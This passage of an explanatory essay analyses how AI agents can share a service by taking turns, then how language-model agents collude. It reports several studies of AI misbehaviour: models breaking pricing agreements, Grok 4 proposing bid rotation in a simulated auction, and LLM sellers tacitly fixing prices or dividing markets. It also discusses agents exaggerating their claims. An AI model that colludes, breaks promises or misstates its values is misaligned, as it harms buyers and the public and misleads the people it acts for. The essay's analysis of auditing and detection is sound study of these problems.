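| Scheduler that serves the most valuable query | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Rotation in which A can buy B's turns for 4 each | 13 | 5 | 0 |
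| Turns in proportion to bids | 12.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

A rotation rule could give A the odd minutes and B the even ones. It needs only a common clock and still works if either agent is replaced, but it wastes a minute whenever the agent whose turn it is has nothing to ask. A shared random draw needs neither memory nor an agreed starting point, and the companies can weight it if they agree on unequal shares. But an agent can lose repeatedly. With even odds, it has a 1 in 32 chance of losing the next five draws.

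A scheduler run by the service can queue the queries so they never collide, and it can skip an idle agent. If it also ranks queries by value, it needs to know the value of each one, and both agents will exaggerate unless they are penalized for false claims.

Side payments handle unequal stakes best, provided the companies can pay each other and have already agreed who owns which turns. B loses 2 by giving up a turn and A gains 6, so any price between 2 and 6 leaves both better off than strict rotation. When stakes are equal, nobody gains from trading turns, though a dominant agent could pay the other 1 a minute to even out the payoffs.

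Bidding is less attractive to the agents. In the mechanism that Yao and colleagues used, each agent pays its bid and receives a share of capacity equal to its share of all bids. If turns were allocated this way, self-interested agents would bid 1.125 (A) and 0.375 (B) a minute, and A would get three-quarters of the turns. Compared with rotation, A would gain slightly and B would lose, because the payments go to the service.

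Binding commitments can help or hurt. If A visibly binds itself to ask every minute, B does best to wait, so each company has a reason to commit first. If both commit at once, they clash every minute from then on. A safer commitment is conditional, such as "I will wait in even minutes as long as you wait in odd ones." Hammond and colleagues note that many results on credible commitment between AI systems are still theoretical. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents commit to shared values, but leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to hold them.

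Non-binding promises are even less reliable when an agent gains by breaking them. Vending Times (2026) describes a simulation in which AI models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the highest average balance. Promises to wait for the traffic service should be more reliable, because an agent doesn't gain by breaking them.

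Training is another possible remedy. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training alone can't reliably produce fair agreements and that systems need a constraint that applies while they run. It cites one study in which training for reward destroyed the balance between negotiators, but also one that recovered nearly equal outcomes by changing the order of the training material. The case for a constraint is stronger when separate companies train the agents, since no company controls how the others' agents learn. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests helping developers reach agreements with each other, perhaps even to build a joint system.

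### When a rule makes reciprocity unnecessary

In Leader, a published rota needs no enforcement, even between agents that will never meet again. Each agent only has to know the rota and expect the other to follow it. If waiting loses an agent more than 3 routes, the service would have to reject queries sent out of turn. In both cases, the agents can take turns by the clock without remembering or trusting each other.

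Reciprocity is still useful when nobody has authority over both agents, or when a rule can't account for changing needs. Suppose that in each minute one company, chosen at random, has urgent work that triples the value of its routes. Strict rotation gives each company an average of 8 a minute. If the agent without urgent work always gives way, the average rises to 9. B gives up 2 so that A gains 6, and A later does the same for B. This is much closer to Trivers's reciprocal altruism than ordinary turn-taking in Leader is, because the giver loses less than the receiver gains.

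It also makes his other conditions relevant again. If an agent that refuses a favour receives none afterwards, granting one benefits an agent only when the discount factor is at least about 0.56. The agents must also tell real urgency from false claims of urgency. A sensible design could therefore use a rota by default and let agents swap turns through a log that both companies can check.

### When taking turns harms somebody else

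Yao and colleagues' bidding game shows why cooperation between agents is not always welcome. With equal valuations of 2, self-interested agents bid 0.5 each and keep 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares of capacity but keep 0.9 each, and the whole gain comes from whoever receives the bids. Hammond and colleagues call such unwanted cooperation *collusion* and treat it as a separate kind of failure because the agents succeed at something others don't want.

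Sellers can collude through *bid rotation*, which the OECD (2025) defines as companies taking turns to be the winning bidder. Suppose a city awards a contract every month. Two sellers who compete for it make no profit, but a seller without a real rival earns 20. By rotating, each seller averages 10 a month at the city's expense.

This is not a Leader game, because a seller that should lose this month can bid slightly less than its partner and earn nearly 20 instead of nothing. If cheating ends the arrangement for good, rotation lasts only when the discount factor is at least 0.62. Compared with sharing the traffic service, bid rotation therefore depends far more on a lasting partner, a record and a future that matters to the sellers. Cartels use similar remedies. According to the OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025), the winner may compensate the losers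 with subcontracts or with payments hidden behind false invoices.

Language-model agents can come up with a turn-taking scheme themselves. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports a simulated auction in which Grok 4, acting as a seller, wrote "Let's rotate who gets the high bid", named the next two sellers in line and told others what price to ask. The excerpt is one of several that another language model flagged as anti-competitive, so it doesn't show how often agents propose such schemes.

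Agents can also divide a market without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language-model firms with lasting memory came to specialise in different products. Each firm then dominates one market, so the firms share the profits without having to remember whose turn it is. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, models in repeated auctions coordinated without communicating in small groups but competed again as the number of bidders grew.

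Adding sellers can raise prices before it lowers them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Mixing models does not reliably prevent collusion either. When a larger and a smaller version of one model were paired, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collusion, and that pressure to make more profit increased collusion.

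Simpler learning programs raise the same concern. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated bidders learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without being told to collude, especially when the network limited how much power could flow. Hammond and colleagues cite a field study of German petrol stations that began to use pricing algorithms. It found that margins rose by 28 percent where two stations competed.

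High prices alone don't prove collusion, which economists define by how sellers would react if one of them cut its price (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026). *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) looked for such reactions among language-model sellers. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the sellers' written plans showed concern about price wars, and they seem to have avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. An auditor who suspects bid rotation could similarly have one agent bid out of turn in a test and watch how the others respond.

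Collusion can also leave each agent's own prices looking normal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that tests of one bidder at a time can't detect coordination between bidders. Suppose two buyers each bid 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller receives 17.5 on average if the buyers choose independently, but 15 if they always bid the same amount, although each buyer still bids 10 and 20 equally often. An auditor has to compare the agents' moves round by round to detect this, or to detect a rotation in which each seller wins half the contracts.

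A log of who asked last helps agents share a traffic service, but a public list of winning bidders helps sellers keep taking turns to win, so the two cases call for opposite designs. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) notes that economists have analysed silent collusion even among bidders who learn only who won. A buyer could make rotation harder by withholding the winners' names for a time or by bringing in new bidders, though transparency rules may limit how much a public buyer can hide.
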